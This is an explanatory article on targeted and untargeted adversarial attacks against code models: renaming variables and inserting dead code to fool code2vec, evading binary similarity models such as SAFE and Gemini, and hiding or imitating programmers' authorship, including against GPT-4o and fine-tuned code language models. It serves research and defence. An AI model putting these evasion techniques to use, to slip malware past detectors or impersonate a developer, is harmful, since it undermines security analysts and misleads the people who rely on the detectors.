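# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on learned code models

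## What does it mean to attack a learned code model?

A learned code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input. Depending on its training, it may output a name for a function, the function's likely author, or a score for how similar two functions are. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate edit to a program that does not change what the program does but causes the model to give a wrong output. The edited program is called an *adversarial example*.

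Such attacks have one of two goals. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. An *untargeted* attack (some papers write "non-targeted") succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

Attacks on code models matter mostly in computer security. Analysts use these models to look for malware, known vulnerabilities and copied code, and people who write malware or copy code want the models to fail.

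### What the models output

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) lists code completion, program repair, summarization, defect detection and clone detection (spotting duplicated code) among the many tasks that code models perform. The form of the output matters more to an attacker than the task, because it determines what counts as a wrong answer.

The simplest output of a code model is a label. For example, code2vec picks a name for a method (a function in a language such as Java). In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) gave it a short sorting routine, and it output `sort` with 98.54% probability. Other models identify the programmer who wrote the code, as in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), or label a function as vulnerable or safe, as in *Revisiting Pre-trained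 Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025).

A similarity model takes two functions and outputs a *similarity score*. Analysts mostly use the score to search. They take one function as the query, score it against every function in a collection (the *pool*), sort the pool by score, and look at the K best matches (the *top-K*). The query can also be an English sentence, in which case the model ranks code that might answer it. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes an attack on this kind of search.

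Generative models output text, such as the rest of a half-written line, an English summary, or a repaired program. Usually more than one output is acceptable, so a wrong output is harder to define than a wrong label.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most similarity models compare two functions by turning each into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and comparing the lists. Training pushes the embeddings of similar functions towards each other.

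Two models that come up often in this literature do this differently. Gemini, from 2017, starts from a function's *control-flow graph*. The nodes of that graph are *basic blocks*, runs of instructions that execute straight through, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. Gemini describes each block by a few hand-chosen features and condenses the whole graph into one vector. SAFE reads the instructions in order, turns each one into a vector, and combines those into a vector for the function. Both then score a pair by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

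cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have many dimensions, but two are enough to show how the score works. Suppose functions A, B and C have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3), each of length 5. For A and B, the product a · b is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the score is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, and the model treats them as very similar. For A and C, the product is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the score is 0. The score doesn't depend on length, so a function at (6, 8), which lies in the same direction as A, would score 1 against it.

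### Why anyone compares compiled functions

Source code would be easier to compare, but the analyst often has none. Manufacturers ship router firmware, and criminals ship malware, as compiled machine code, frequently *stripped* of function names and variable types. A similarity model lets the analyst check an unknown function against functions already studied, such as standard library routines, known malware, and functions with published vulnerabilities. These searches can be large; *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real World Vulnerability Detection* covers a search for vulnerable code across 60,000 firmware images from 200 vendors.

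Comparing compiled functions is difficult because one source function has many compiled forms. Compilers choose different instructions, and each compiler has optimization levels, from O0 (translate more or less literally) to O3 (rearrange heavily for speed). In *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024) compiled eight open-source C projects with two compilers, gcc and clang, at O0 and at O3. They kept the functions for which this gave exactly four versions, which are called *variants* of each other. A good similarity model gives two variants a high score even though their instructions may look very different, and it ranks a query's variants near the top.

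So these models already have to handle large changes that preserve behaviour. An attacker looks for other behaviour-preserving changes that compilers do not make.

### What code has that images lack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, working with images. They altered a set of unrelated photographs so slightly that the changes were hardly visible, and the image classifier AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich".

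Standard attacks on image models use the model's gradients to calculate which way to shift each pixel value slightly. This method doesn't carry over directly to code, because programs are discrete and nothing lies halfway between an `add` instruction and a `jmp`. A code model's gradients still give a direction in which to move the feature vector, but the resulting vector may not correspond to any program. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, first posted by Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues in 2023, calls this the inverse feature mapping problem. An attacker therefore has to use edits that somebody could really make to a program, and choose among them with gradients or by trial and error.

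The edited program must also still run and do what it did before. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that human readers tolerate small errors in a text, but a single wrong bit can break a program.

The edit need not be small. Attacks on images limit the size of the edit as a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same object, but attacks on code can directly require the program to behave the same. In one of the untargeted tests by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, with a pool of 128 functions and no penalty for size, successful adversarial examples contained about 246 new instructions on average. The researchers don't require the change to be imperceptible, only that the result look plausible to a person who inspects it. Several models also limit the edit because they read only so much of a function. Uhm and colleagues give a cap of 512 instructions for SAFE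 and 256 tokens for BinShot.

### Edits that preserve behaviour

Published attacks mostly use five of these *semantics-preserving changes*, shown below. The first and fourth snippets are source code; the others are assembly, the readable form of machine code.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming: a variable gets a new name everywhere it occurs. | `array[j] > array[j+1]` | `ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]` |
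| Reordering: neighbouring instructions that do not depend on each other swap places. | `mov ebp, ebx; test eax, eax` | `test eax, eax; mov ebp, ebx` |
| Splitting a block: a jump to the very next instruction cuts one basic block in two. | `add rax, 1; mov rbx, rax` | `add rax, 1; jmp L; L: mov rbx, rax` |
| Code that never runs: new instructions sit behind a condition that is always false. | `int cond = 1;` | `int cond = 1; int v = 0; if (v == 1) { ... }` |
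| Code whose effects are undone: later instructions cancel what earlier ones did. | `mov rax, rdi` | `pushfq; sub rcx, 0xc91a; add rcx, 0xc91a; popfq; mov rax, rdi` |

The first row is a real attack. Yefet and colleagues changed only the variable name `array` to `ttypes` in their sorting routine, and code2vec's output went from `sort` to `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. In another test, they kept the name `array` and added an unused variable, `int upperhexdigits`, which changed the output to `escape`.

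An edit that seems to preserve a program's behaviour can still change it. The instructions `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both set a register to zero, but the second also overwrites the processor's status flags, so the swap is safe only if no later instruction needs the old flags. The edit in the last row of the table saves and restores the flags (`pushfq`, `popfq`) for the same reason. Researchers deal with this risk in different ways. Yefet and colleagues only renamed variables and added unused code, which is safe without any analysis of the program. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* reports attacks in which GPT-4 rewrote programs using 28 prompts, and the researchers then checked that each rewrite still worked. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues edited a disassembled representation of each function, not the executable file, so they relied on the design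 of the edits to guarantee that behaviour was preserved. Editing finished binaries is slower. One set of transformations that Uhm and colleagues tried exceeded a two-hour limit on 23 of 620 files.

An edit also has to change something the model uses. Compiling a program removes its variable names, so renaming them has no effect on a model that takes machine code as input. An attacker can rename registers instead, say `ebx` to `ecx`, but even that doesn't affect Gemini, which uses coarse properties of each block, such as counts of instruction types.

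The effect of a change to a program can depend heavily on which features of the code a model uses. Uhm and colleagues shuffled the order in which basic blocks appear in a file, leaving the jumps between them intact. Recall, the share of truly matching pairs that a model recognizes, fell from 0.905 to 0.857 for Gemini, which works from the control-flow graph, and from 0.972 to 0.036 for BinShot, which does not use the graph.

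Software engineers also make such edits without an attacker in mind, to check that a model's answer stays the same when the code's behaviour is unchanged. They call this *metamorphic testing*. Asgari and colleagues note that the same practice is also called "adversarial attacks", "counterfactual examples" and "obfuscation".

### What the attacker knows

Papers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the usual three levels. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. A *grey-box* attacker's knowledge falls between the two and might include, for instance, which features the model extracts but not its parameters.

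The attack by Yefet and colleagues is white-box because it needs gradients from the model or from a similar one. Such access is realistic if the model is public, but a commercial antivirus service that runs on a remote server requires a black-box attack. In the 2023 study, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues show how a little knowledge of the model helps an attacker in practice. The instruction set of an ordinary PC processor has 3,684 instruction variants by one count, not counting the choice of registers, so trying them all at every step is infeasible. An attacker who knows which instructions the model treats as distinct can limit the search to those.

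"Black-box" is a loose term, though. The black-box attackers in both studies led by Capozzi have generous access, with unlimited queries and the exact similarity score returned each time. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) presents a targeted attack on models of compiled functions that makes no queries. The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* falls between these. It uses white-box access to one small model to build adversarial examples, then tries them on larger or closed models. An adversarial example that works on a model it was not built for is said to *transfer*.

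All of these attacks happen after training has finished. Tampering with the training data is a different threat, *poisoning*, with its own literature.

### The two goals

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues give an example of each goal. In the targeted attack, an attacker wants to hide a malicious function in a device's firmware, and edits it until the model rates it as similar to one specific harmless function that the defender already trusts. In the untargeted attack, an attacker has copied a function and edits the copy until the model no longer matches it to the original, regardless of what else the copy then resembles.

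The same idea applies to labels. The `ttypes` edit was a targeted attack because the researchers had chosen the name `contains` before they began. If they had accepted any name except `sort`, it would have been untargeted.

An attack is "targeted" only if it aims for a particular wrong answer. The term is easy to misread because targeted and untargeted attacks both start from a particular program and aim at a particular model, which many papers call the "target model" in both cases. Uhm and colleagues avoid the word by naming the resulting error, which is a false negative when the model judges similar functions to be dissimilar and a false positive when it judges dissimilar functions to be similar.

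The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks comes from image classification. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguished between changing an image so that the model assigns it to any other class and changing it so that the model assigns it to a chosen class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then defined the two kinds of adversarial example as "untargeted" and "targeted".

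The vectors from earlier show that an edit can help both kinds of attack, or help one and hurt the other. Function A sits at (3, 4) and C at (4, −3), with a score of 0 between them. Suppose an attacker edits A until its embedding is (5, 0). Its score against C rises to 0.8, and its score against the original A drops from 1 to 0.6. This helps both a targeted attack, which needs A to pass for C, and an untargeted one. If the edits move A to (−4, 3) instead, its score against the original A drops to 0, which is even better for the untargeted attack. But its score against C falls to −1, the lowest value a cosine can take, so the targeted attack is further from its goal than before any edits.

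## How do the two goals differ when the model picks a label?

Let f be a model that gives every program exactly one label, and let c be a program that it labels correctly, so that f(c) = y. The attacker searches the programs that behave like c for an altered version, c′. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(c′) ≠ y

A targeted attack needs a wrong label t, fixed before the search starts, and succeeds if

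f(c′) = t

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, because the target label t differs from the correct label y. An untargeted success would also have been a targeted one if the attacker had chosen the resulting wrong label in advance.

Suppose a model has K labels, and an attacker with unlimited time attacks the same programs once without a target and once for each of the K − 1 wrong labels. The untargeted success rate is at least as high as the rate for the easiest target, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. It is at most the sum of the targeted rates, because each untargeted success produces one of the wrong labels. The average targeted rate therefore lies between the untargeted rate divided by K − 1 and the untargeted rate itself. With 100 labels and an untargeted rate of 100%, the average targeted rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 100%.

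All of this assumes that the labels are mutually exclusive, so it doesn't hold for similarity models, which can rate one function as highly similar to two others at once.

Targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal when a model has only two labels. A vulnerability detector that can only answer "vulnerable" or "clean" has one wrong answer per program, so any attack that causes an error also produces the chosen label. An attacker might want vulnerable code to pass as clean to get it through a review, or clean code to be marked vulnerable to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. These two attacks start from different programs, and a model can be much weaker against one than the other, a difference that a pooled success rate hides.

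### One gradient, two directions

Yefet and colleagues used the same method for both goals in their 2019 study, which makes the difference easy to see. For a model with weights θ, let the *loss* J(θ, c, y) be a number that is small when the model gives label y a high probability for program c. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ, while the attack keeps θ fixed and changes one variable name in the program.

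It represents the current name as a *one-hot vector* v, a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the name in use. The gradient ∇J, taken with respect to v, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the length of the step. The two goals then give two update rules:

targeted: v′ = v − η ∇J(θ, c, t)

untargeted: v′ = v + η ∇J(θ, c, y)

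The targeted update rule lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants, while the untargeted rule raises the loss for the correct label, regardless of which other labels become more likely.

The two rules can pick different edits. In an invented example, the model gives a sorting routine the name `sort` with 90% probability, `get` with 7% and `contains` with 3%. One new variable name would change these to 40%, 55% and 5%, and another would change them to 45%, 5% and 50%. The untargeted rule picks the first name because it lowers the probability of `sort` more, while a rule aimed at `contains` picks the second. Both names make the model mislabel the routine, but only the second makes it predict `contains`. If `sort` and `contains` were the only labels, their probabilities would add up to 1, so the two rules would step in the same direction.

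After a gradient step, v′ has values spread over the whole vocabulary, so it no longer represents a single name. The attack renames the variable to the name with the highest value and runs the model to check whether the label changed as required. If not, it computes a new gradient from the new name and tries again. For code2vec, the search followed the best two names at each of two steps, so it tried at most six names per program.

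### How much the choice of target costs

The researchers tested code2vec on Java methods from projects outside its training data. They kept only methods that had a variable to rename and whose names the model predicted correctly, so any change of label was caused by the attack. They drew ten target labels at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. One version of each attack renamed one variable, and the other added one unused variable at the end of the method. The table gives the share of methods on which each attack failed.

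| Goal | Renaming a variable | Adding an unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 6.00% | 21.83% |
| Target `mergeFrom` | 10.39% | 22.65% |
| Target `init` | 48.44% | 87.62% |
| Target `run` | 51.52% | 77.63% |
| Target `load` | 55.65% | 86.65% |
| Target `remove` | 63.15% | 80.02% |
| Target `add` | 68.60% | 93.75% |
| Target `value` | 76.75% | 98.33% |
| Target `size` | 78.27% | 95.96% |
| Target `isEmpty` | 79.04% | 87.63% |
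| Target `clear` | 82.80% | 97.89% |

Renaming a variable succeeded 39% of the time on average across the ten targets, compared with 94% when there was no target. The gap looks much smaller in the study's abstract, which gives success rates of "up to" 89% for targeted attacks and 94% for untargeted ones, because the 89% is for the easiest target, `mergeFrom`, alone. Attacks aimed at the next easiest, `init`, succeeded about 52% of the time. Adding an unused variable changes less of the code than renaming one, and with this weaker edit the gap was even wider. The average success rate was about 17% with a target and 78% without one.

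The untargeted attack hardly needed the gradient. When the researchers gave a variable a random name from the vocabulary, with the same number of tries, code2vec's prediction changed from correct to wrong on 65.90% of the methods. A high untargeted success rate on this model therefore mostly reflects how easily its predictions change. For a targeted attack, simply naming the variable after the wanted label worked only about 11% of the time on average. Choosing the name that the training data most strongly associates with the wanted label worked better. This method needs the training data but no gradient, and it beat the gradient attack on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom`.

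Yefet and colleagues report the failure rate of targeted attacks as "robustness", counting the model as robust whenever it doesn't give the target label. If the attacker wants `clear` and the model's answer changes from `sort` to `get`, the model is now wrong but still counts as robust. The 82.80% for `clear` therefore includes both methods that code2vec still named correctly and methods that it named wrongly in some other way. Only the untargeted figure measures how often the model's answer stayed correct.

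In practice, an untargeted attack can succeed less often than a targeted one. In one test, researchers put a filter in front of code2vec to blank out variable names that looked out of place. The renaming attack aimed at `load` then succeeded on 39.73% of the methods, and the untargeted attack on only 25.65%. Every `load` success would also have counted as an untargeted success, so an untargeted attacker would have done better to run the `load` attack. Untargeted adversarial examples must exist wherever targeted ones do, but a search for any other label may miss them, particularly when, as here, the attacker doesn't know about the filter.

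The gap was much narrower for two other models, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which read a C# program as a graph and choose which variable belongs in a blank slot. Each slot had between two and five candidates, whereas code2vec chose from about 200,000 possible names. The attack renamed a variable that was neither the right answer nor the target. Against GGNN, it failed in 57.99% of cases without a target and 69.00% with a randomly chosen target. Against GNN-FiLM, it failed in 83.55% and 87.62% of cases, respectively.

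Requiring a specific target reduced the number of successful attacks by about a quarter on either graph model and by nearly three fifths on code2vec. The graph models choose among fewer labels, which should narrow the gap between the two goals, and the goals are identical in a slot with only two candidates. But the graph models also do a different task and have far fewer parameters and more layers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the narrowing comes from the number of labels.

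### Hiding an author and imitating one

The two goals are easiest to understand in authorship attribution, where the label is a person. An untargeted attack hides who wrote a program, and a targeted attack makes it look like the work of a particular person. *RoPGen* (2022) calls these *hiding* and *imitation*, and its formal condition for imitation is the one given above, with authors as labels. Other papers call the first "evasion" or "dodging" and the second "impersonation".

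People can achieve both goals by hand. In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018), Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno asked C and C++ programmers to forge other people's coding style. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (Meng, Miller and Jha, 2018) summarizes the results. The 28 participants received code by two authors and rewrote one author's code to look like the other's. They hid the real author in 80% of cases and passed the code off as the intended author's in 70%. All the participants were trying to imitate a specific author, so the ten-point difference presumably consists of forgeries that were attributed to a third person.

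Meng and colleagues automated the attack for compiled programs. They also described a third goal, *confidence loss*, in which the attacker removes so much of the author's style from a program that the classifier abstains. They didn't test it because most classifiers of the time couldn't abstain. Abstaining counts as an untargeted success if the attacker only has to prevent the right answer, but not under Meng and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to name a wrong author. The option to abstain also makes the two goals differ for a two-label detector, since a detector that can output "vulnerable", "clean" or "unsure" has two possible outputs other than the right one.

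Their attack builds on the one that Carlini and Wagner devised for images. A neural network gives each author i a raw score zᵢ, and the highest score wins. With y for the true author and s for a safety margin, the attack tries to bring one of these quantities down to zero while changing few features of the program:

hiding: max(z_y − (highest score among the others) + s, 0)

imitating t: max((highest score among the others) − z_t + s, 0)

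Suppose the model scores the true author 5, Ann 4 and Bob 1, and the attack must make a wrong author win by a margin of 1. To hide the true author, the attack can make either Ann or Bob the top scorer, and the smaller gap to close is Ann's, 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. To imitate Bob, it must close a gap of 5 − 1 + 1 = 5 and also raise Bob's score above Ann's. Each additional author is another label that would hide the true author, but also another score that Bob's must exceed.

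The experiment supports this. The researchers drew K authors at random from about 1,000 contestants in Google Code Jam, a programming competition, and trained a classifier on their compiled programs. They ran one hiding attack and K − 1 imitation attacks, one per wrong author, on every test program the classifier got right. They did this five times for each K.

| Authors (K) | Hiding succeeded | Imitation succeeded | Authors within reach of one program, on average |
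|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 3.5 of 4 |
| 15 | 93% | 51% | 7.1 of 14 |
| 30 | 98% | 47% | 13.6 of 29 |
| 50 | 100% | 31% | 15.2 of 49 |
| 100 | 100% | 14% | 13.9 of 99 |

The last column is the imitation rate multiplied by K − 1, and it barely changes from 30 authors upwards. A typical program could pass for the work of about 14 other people whether the list held 30 names or 100, and the imitation rate fell because the list grew. The study's averages, 96% for hiding and 46% for imitation, therefore depend on which values of K they include. The equal rates at five authors are also less reliable than they look because, with about eight programs per author and one in eight held back for testing, they are based on roughly 25 programs.

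Hiding and imitation attacks also failed for different reasons. Every failed hiding attack was due to the researchers being unable to edit features that describe control flow or come from a decompiler. That explained only about a third of the failed imitations. In the rest, the search found no set of feature values that the model would attribute to the intended author and that a real program could have.

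### Imitation in source code

Yefet and colleagues wrote that edits such as swapping two statements don't allow targeted attacks, because such edits have no gradient. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) carried out targeted attacks without a gradient in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. They wrote 36 automatic transformations for C++ and used Monte-Carlo tree search to chain them together. The search tries short sequences of edits, gets the classifier's scores after each sequence, keeps the first edit of the most promising branch, and repeats from there. When the goal is to hide the real author, the search stops once the classifier predicts anyone else, but when the goal is to imitate a particular author, it stops only when the classifier predicts that author.

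In one example, four edits were enough to make the model attribute one contestant's solution to another contestant. The attack added a `typedef` (a new name for a data type), turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a declaration out of the loop, and replaced the C++ output command with the older `printf`. All four edits matched the second contestant's habits, although the attack had no access to that contestant's solution to the problem.

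The researchers attacked two classifiers, each trained to tell 204 Code Jam authors apart with about 90% accuracy. Hiding the true author succeeded on 99.2% and 99.1% of the correctly classified files. For imitation, they tested all 380 ordered pairs of 20 randomly chosen authors, with eight files per pair. When the attacker had two sample files by the person to be imitated, 77.3% of attempts succeeded against one classifier and 81.3% against the other. Without the samples, the rates were 71.2% and 69.1%. Imitation succeeded 52% of the time when the attacker never queried the real classifier and worked instead on a substitute trained on separate data.

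These imitation rates are far above the 14% that Meng and colleagues got with half as many authors, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Source code also contains more detail for an attacker to copy than compiled programs do. Between 38% and 48% of the edits in successful imitations inserted typical names, constants and type definitions, taken from the sample files when the attacker had them. Compilation removes much of this detail. The search used on compiled programs also had to leave whole groups of features unchanged.

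Targeted attacks also needed more editing. Against one of the two classifiers, a few small changes, such as an added `include` line, were often enough to hide the author, but no imitations were found that needed so little editing. As with `mergeFrom` and `clear`, success depended heavily on the target. Almost anyone could imitate most of the 20 authors, but two were much harder to imitate.

Quiring and colleagues also point out that evading such a classifier doesn't make a programmer anonymous, because the classifier always attributes the code to someone. A programmer who evades it shifts the attribution to another person, even if nobody chose that person. Anonymity would require a group of people who all look equally likely to have written the code. This is close to the confidence loss that Meng and colleagues described but didn't test.

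### Authorship attacks since 2025

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) covers only untargeted attacks, which hide a program's author, and gives as its reason that earlier studies found them more effective than targeted ones. With the same edits and a good search, those studies could hardly have found otherwise. Their finding is a reason to expect higher success rates from untargeted attacks, but it leaves open whether anyone can imitate a given author against these newer models.

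The success rates are lower than in 2019. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and attacked them with 35,498 rewrites by GPT-4 that had passed all their checks. For six of the models, between 15.72% and 28.74% of the rewrites succeeded. The rate was 56.57% for Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly fine-tune, and 42.18% for an older model that builds on code2vec.

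The rewrites behind these rates each applied a single kind of change, chosen without looking at the model's output, whereas the tree search used by Quiring and colleagues kept editing until it succeeded or ran out of changes to try. The gap between these rates and their 99% therefore doesn't show that authors have become hard to hide. The study of these rewrites also shows how much the method of attack matters. ALERT, which only renames variables but uses the model's confidence to decide which ones to rename first, succeeded 67% to 80% of the time on five of the models. Renaming by GPT-4 succeeded 18% to 25% of the time on the same five.

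The best recent evidence on imitation comes from *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which turns attribution into a two-label problem by showing general-purpose chatbots two C++ programs and asking whether the same person wrote both. The paper tests hiding, which here means turning a true "yes" into a "no", by giving one of an author's two programs somebody else's style. It tests imitation, which means turning a true "no" into a "yes", by giving a stranger's program the author's style. The edits come from the attacks of Quiring and colleagues and of *RoPGen*. The table shows the results for the simplest prompt, with 100 pairs of each kind.

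| Model and edits | True matches missed (hiding) | False matches (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, edits by tree search | 68 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, edits from *RoPGen* | 69 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no attack | 33 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits by tree search | 83 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits from *RoPGen* | 87 | 3 |

Hiding an author's identity worked very well, while imitating another author hardly worked at all. This may be partly because both sets of edits come from attacks on older classifiers. The task also favors hiding, because any edit that makes a program look odd pushes the answer towards "different authors". That answer is wrong when the programs share an author and right when they don't, so clumsy edits help an attacker who hides but not one who imitates.

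Choi and colleagues conclude that language models seem to withstand these attacks better than older classifiers do, but they base this on both kinds of pair combined. GPT-4o's 60% accuracy under the tree-search edits is the average of 88% on the imitation pairs and a worse-than-chance 32% on the hiding pairs. A longer prompt reduced the missed matches to 44, but with that prompt GPT-4o already gave 24 false matches before any attack, so to some extent the prompt only changes how readily the model answers "yes".

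False matches are the errors that matter when someone takes over a trusted programmer's account. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, built a detector for this case. It compares each new *commit*, a single submitted change to a project, with earlier commits under the same name. The detector flags commits that look like nobody's work, so an intruder can't get past it just by hiding their own style and has to imitate the account's owner.

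On Linux kernel history, the detector's model scored a pair of commits by the same author higher than a pair by different authors 93% of the time. The researchers also tested the detector retrospectively on two real attacks. It ranked both forged commits from a 2021 attack on the PHP language among the most suspicious 1.03%. For 28 forgeries from the 2026 ForceMemo campaign, a reviewer reading from most to least suspicious would typically have reached the forged commit after reading 0.8% of a project's commits.

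Neither group of intruders could have tuned its commits against the detector, which didn't exist yet, so these results are for ordinary forgeries. An intruder trying to imitate someone could at least reword the commit messages, since that can't break the program. When the model compared pairs of commits, its average accuracy came mainly from those messages. But the researchers found that the detector also needs the code, so a well-forged message may not be enough to fool it.

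## Why are source and target the same function in an untargeted similarity attack?

Unlike a model that labels single programs, a similarity model takes two functions and can only be wrong about the pair. An attacker therefore has to choose which function to compare the altered one with.

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues define both goals formally. Let sim(a, b) be the model's similarity score, a number from 0 to 1, and let f₁ be the source function, which the attacker edits. Either attack looks for a function f_adv that behaves exactly like f₁. A targeted attack also needs a second function f₂, the target, and succeeds if

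sim(f_adv, f₂) ≥ τ_T

An untargeted attack succeeds if

sim(f₁, f_adv) ≤ τ_U

The attacker chooses the thresholds τ_T and τ_U. The study used 0.8 and 0.5, based on the models' scores for known similar and dissimilar pairs.

The untargeted condition doesn't mention f₂. An untargeted attacker wants the model to stop giving the right answer, so the test must use a pair whose right answer is certain. Since f_adv does the same thing as f₁, the right answer for that pair is "similar". An unrelated function couldn't replace f₁, because a low score would then be correct. The edited function is therefore compared with its own original, and in the researchers' words source and target "have to coincide". Each test case starts as an *identical pair*, the same function twice.

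### What an identical pair fixes in advance

Two copies of a function get the same embedding, and the cosine of a vector with itself is 1. Every untargeted case therefore starts at a score of 1, and none can meet the success condition before the attack begins. The starting score of a targeted case depends on the embeddings of the two functions, and a few cases start above 0.8. Such a score isn't necessarily a mistake. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues point out that models also give high scores to functions that come from different source code but do similar things, and that users want them to.

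Untargeted cases are easy to compare with each other because they all start from a score of 1. If the score ends at 0.4, the attack has lowered it by 0.6. Targeted attacks start from different scores, so one that ends at 0.85 may have raised the score by 0.5 or by 0.05.

When source and target are the same function, they also start with the same length and control flow. A targeted attacker may have to make a short function without loops look to the model like a long one with many loops. In an untargeted test, any difference the model measures at the end comes from the edits, not from its usual difficulty matching code from different compilers.

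The untargeted attacker does lose the advantage of having a target to copy from. In their false-positive attack, Uhm and colleagues sampled instructions from the target function, 20 candidates at a time. They tried each candidate in code that never runs, at the start of the altered function, and kept the one that raised the similarity score most. In an untargeted attack, the other function in the pair is the original, and adding more of the original's instructions to the altered copy is unlikely to make the two look different.

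But the attacker can take code from other functions. *FuncFooler* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) took instructions from the functions in the pool that the model ranked as least similar to the source. Any of those functions could be the donor, because it didn't matter which one the result came to resemble. The attack reduced the accuracy of three models to below 5% while changing less than 13% of the instructions. Formally, it succeeds when the original drops out of the altered function's top-K. This condition also compares a function with itself, but by rank instead of score.

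### A gradient of zero

The identical pair causes a problem for attacks that follow a gradient. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give the gradient of cosine similarity with respect to one of the two vectors. For vectors a and b at an angle φ, its size is

sin φ / |a|

The functions A and C from earlier, at (3, 4) and (4, −3), are at right angles, so the gradient with respect to A has size 1/5 = 0.2. If we compare A with itself, φ is 0 and so is the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to anything that feeds into the embedding, such as an instruction count, is also zero.

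The same conclusion follows without the formula. An identical pair already has the maximum score of 1, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its maximum. An untargeted search that starts from the unaltered function therefore has no gradient to follow.

The score also changes very little near that point. Turning the embedding by one degree lowers a cosine of 1 by only 0.00015. At 60 degrees from the original, one more degree lowers it by 0.015, about a hundred times as much.

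The usual remedy is a random first step. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes the problem for classifiers. Its method searches for the small input change that alters the model's output most. The difference between the outputs for the original and altered inputs is smallest when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is always zero. The method therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient at that point, and uses it as the direction of the next tiny step. Each round brings the step closer to the direction in which the output is most sensitive, and one round was enough for good results on several benchmarks. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) applies the same remedy to cosine distance for embeddings of people's voices.

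The white-box attack by Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues also begins with a random change. Against SAFE, for example, it fills the added code with random real instructions before computing any gradient. It does this for both targeted and untargeted attacks, so the researchers may not have intended it to avoid the zero gradient, but the untargeted attack couldn't start without some such change.

Other attacks don't have this problem. The black-box attacks in the same study don't need a gradient, because they insert one whole instruction at a time and compare the scores before and after. The untargeted rule that Yefet and colleagues used on code2vec does need one, but a model that predicts labels normally gives the right label a probability slightly below 1, so the gradient of the loss isn't zero.

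### The easier attack covers the larger angle

In the illustrative numbers below, the score is the raw cosine of two embeddings, so every score corresponds to an angle.

Suppose f₁ and f₂ start with a similarity of 0.37, the average that the models in the 2023 study gave dissimilar pairs. Their embeddings are then 68.3° apart. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 36.9°, so the targeted attack must turn the embedding of f₁ by at least 31.4°, and further unless it turns straight towards f₂. The untargeted attack needs a score of 0.5, so it must turn the embedding 60° from its original direction. That is almost twice as far, but the turn can be in any direction.

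| Embedding of the altered function | Similarity to the original f₁ | Similarity to f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Turned 31.4° straight towards f₂ | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Turned 60° straight towards f₂ | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Turned 60° at right angles to that path | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Turned 60° directly away from f₂ | 0.50 | −0.62 |

The last three rows are all untargeted successes, but only one of them is also a targeted success. For a turn of any size ψ, the similarity to f₂ becomes

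0.37 cos ψ + 0.93 k sin ψ

where k measures how well the direction of the turn is aimed at f₂. It is 1 for a turn straight towards f₂, 0 for a turn at right angles to that path, and −1 for a turn directly away. This expression can only reach 0.8 if k is at least 0.76, which means that the turn must be aimed within about 40° of the direct path. If the aim is worse than that, the targeted attack fails however far it turns the embedding.

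A random direction would often be good enough in three dimensions, but it almost never is in high dimensions, because two random vectors are nearly at right angles there. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) shows how quickly their cosine similarity falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions, the magnitude of k is typically only about 0.1 for a random direction. Turning the embedding by 60° in such a direction achieves the untargeted goal and usually makes the function less similar to f₂.

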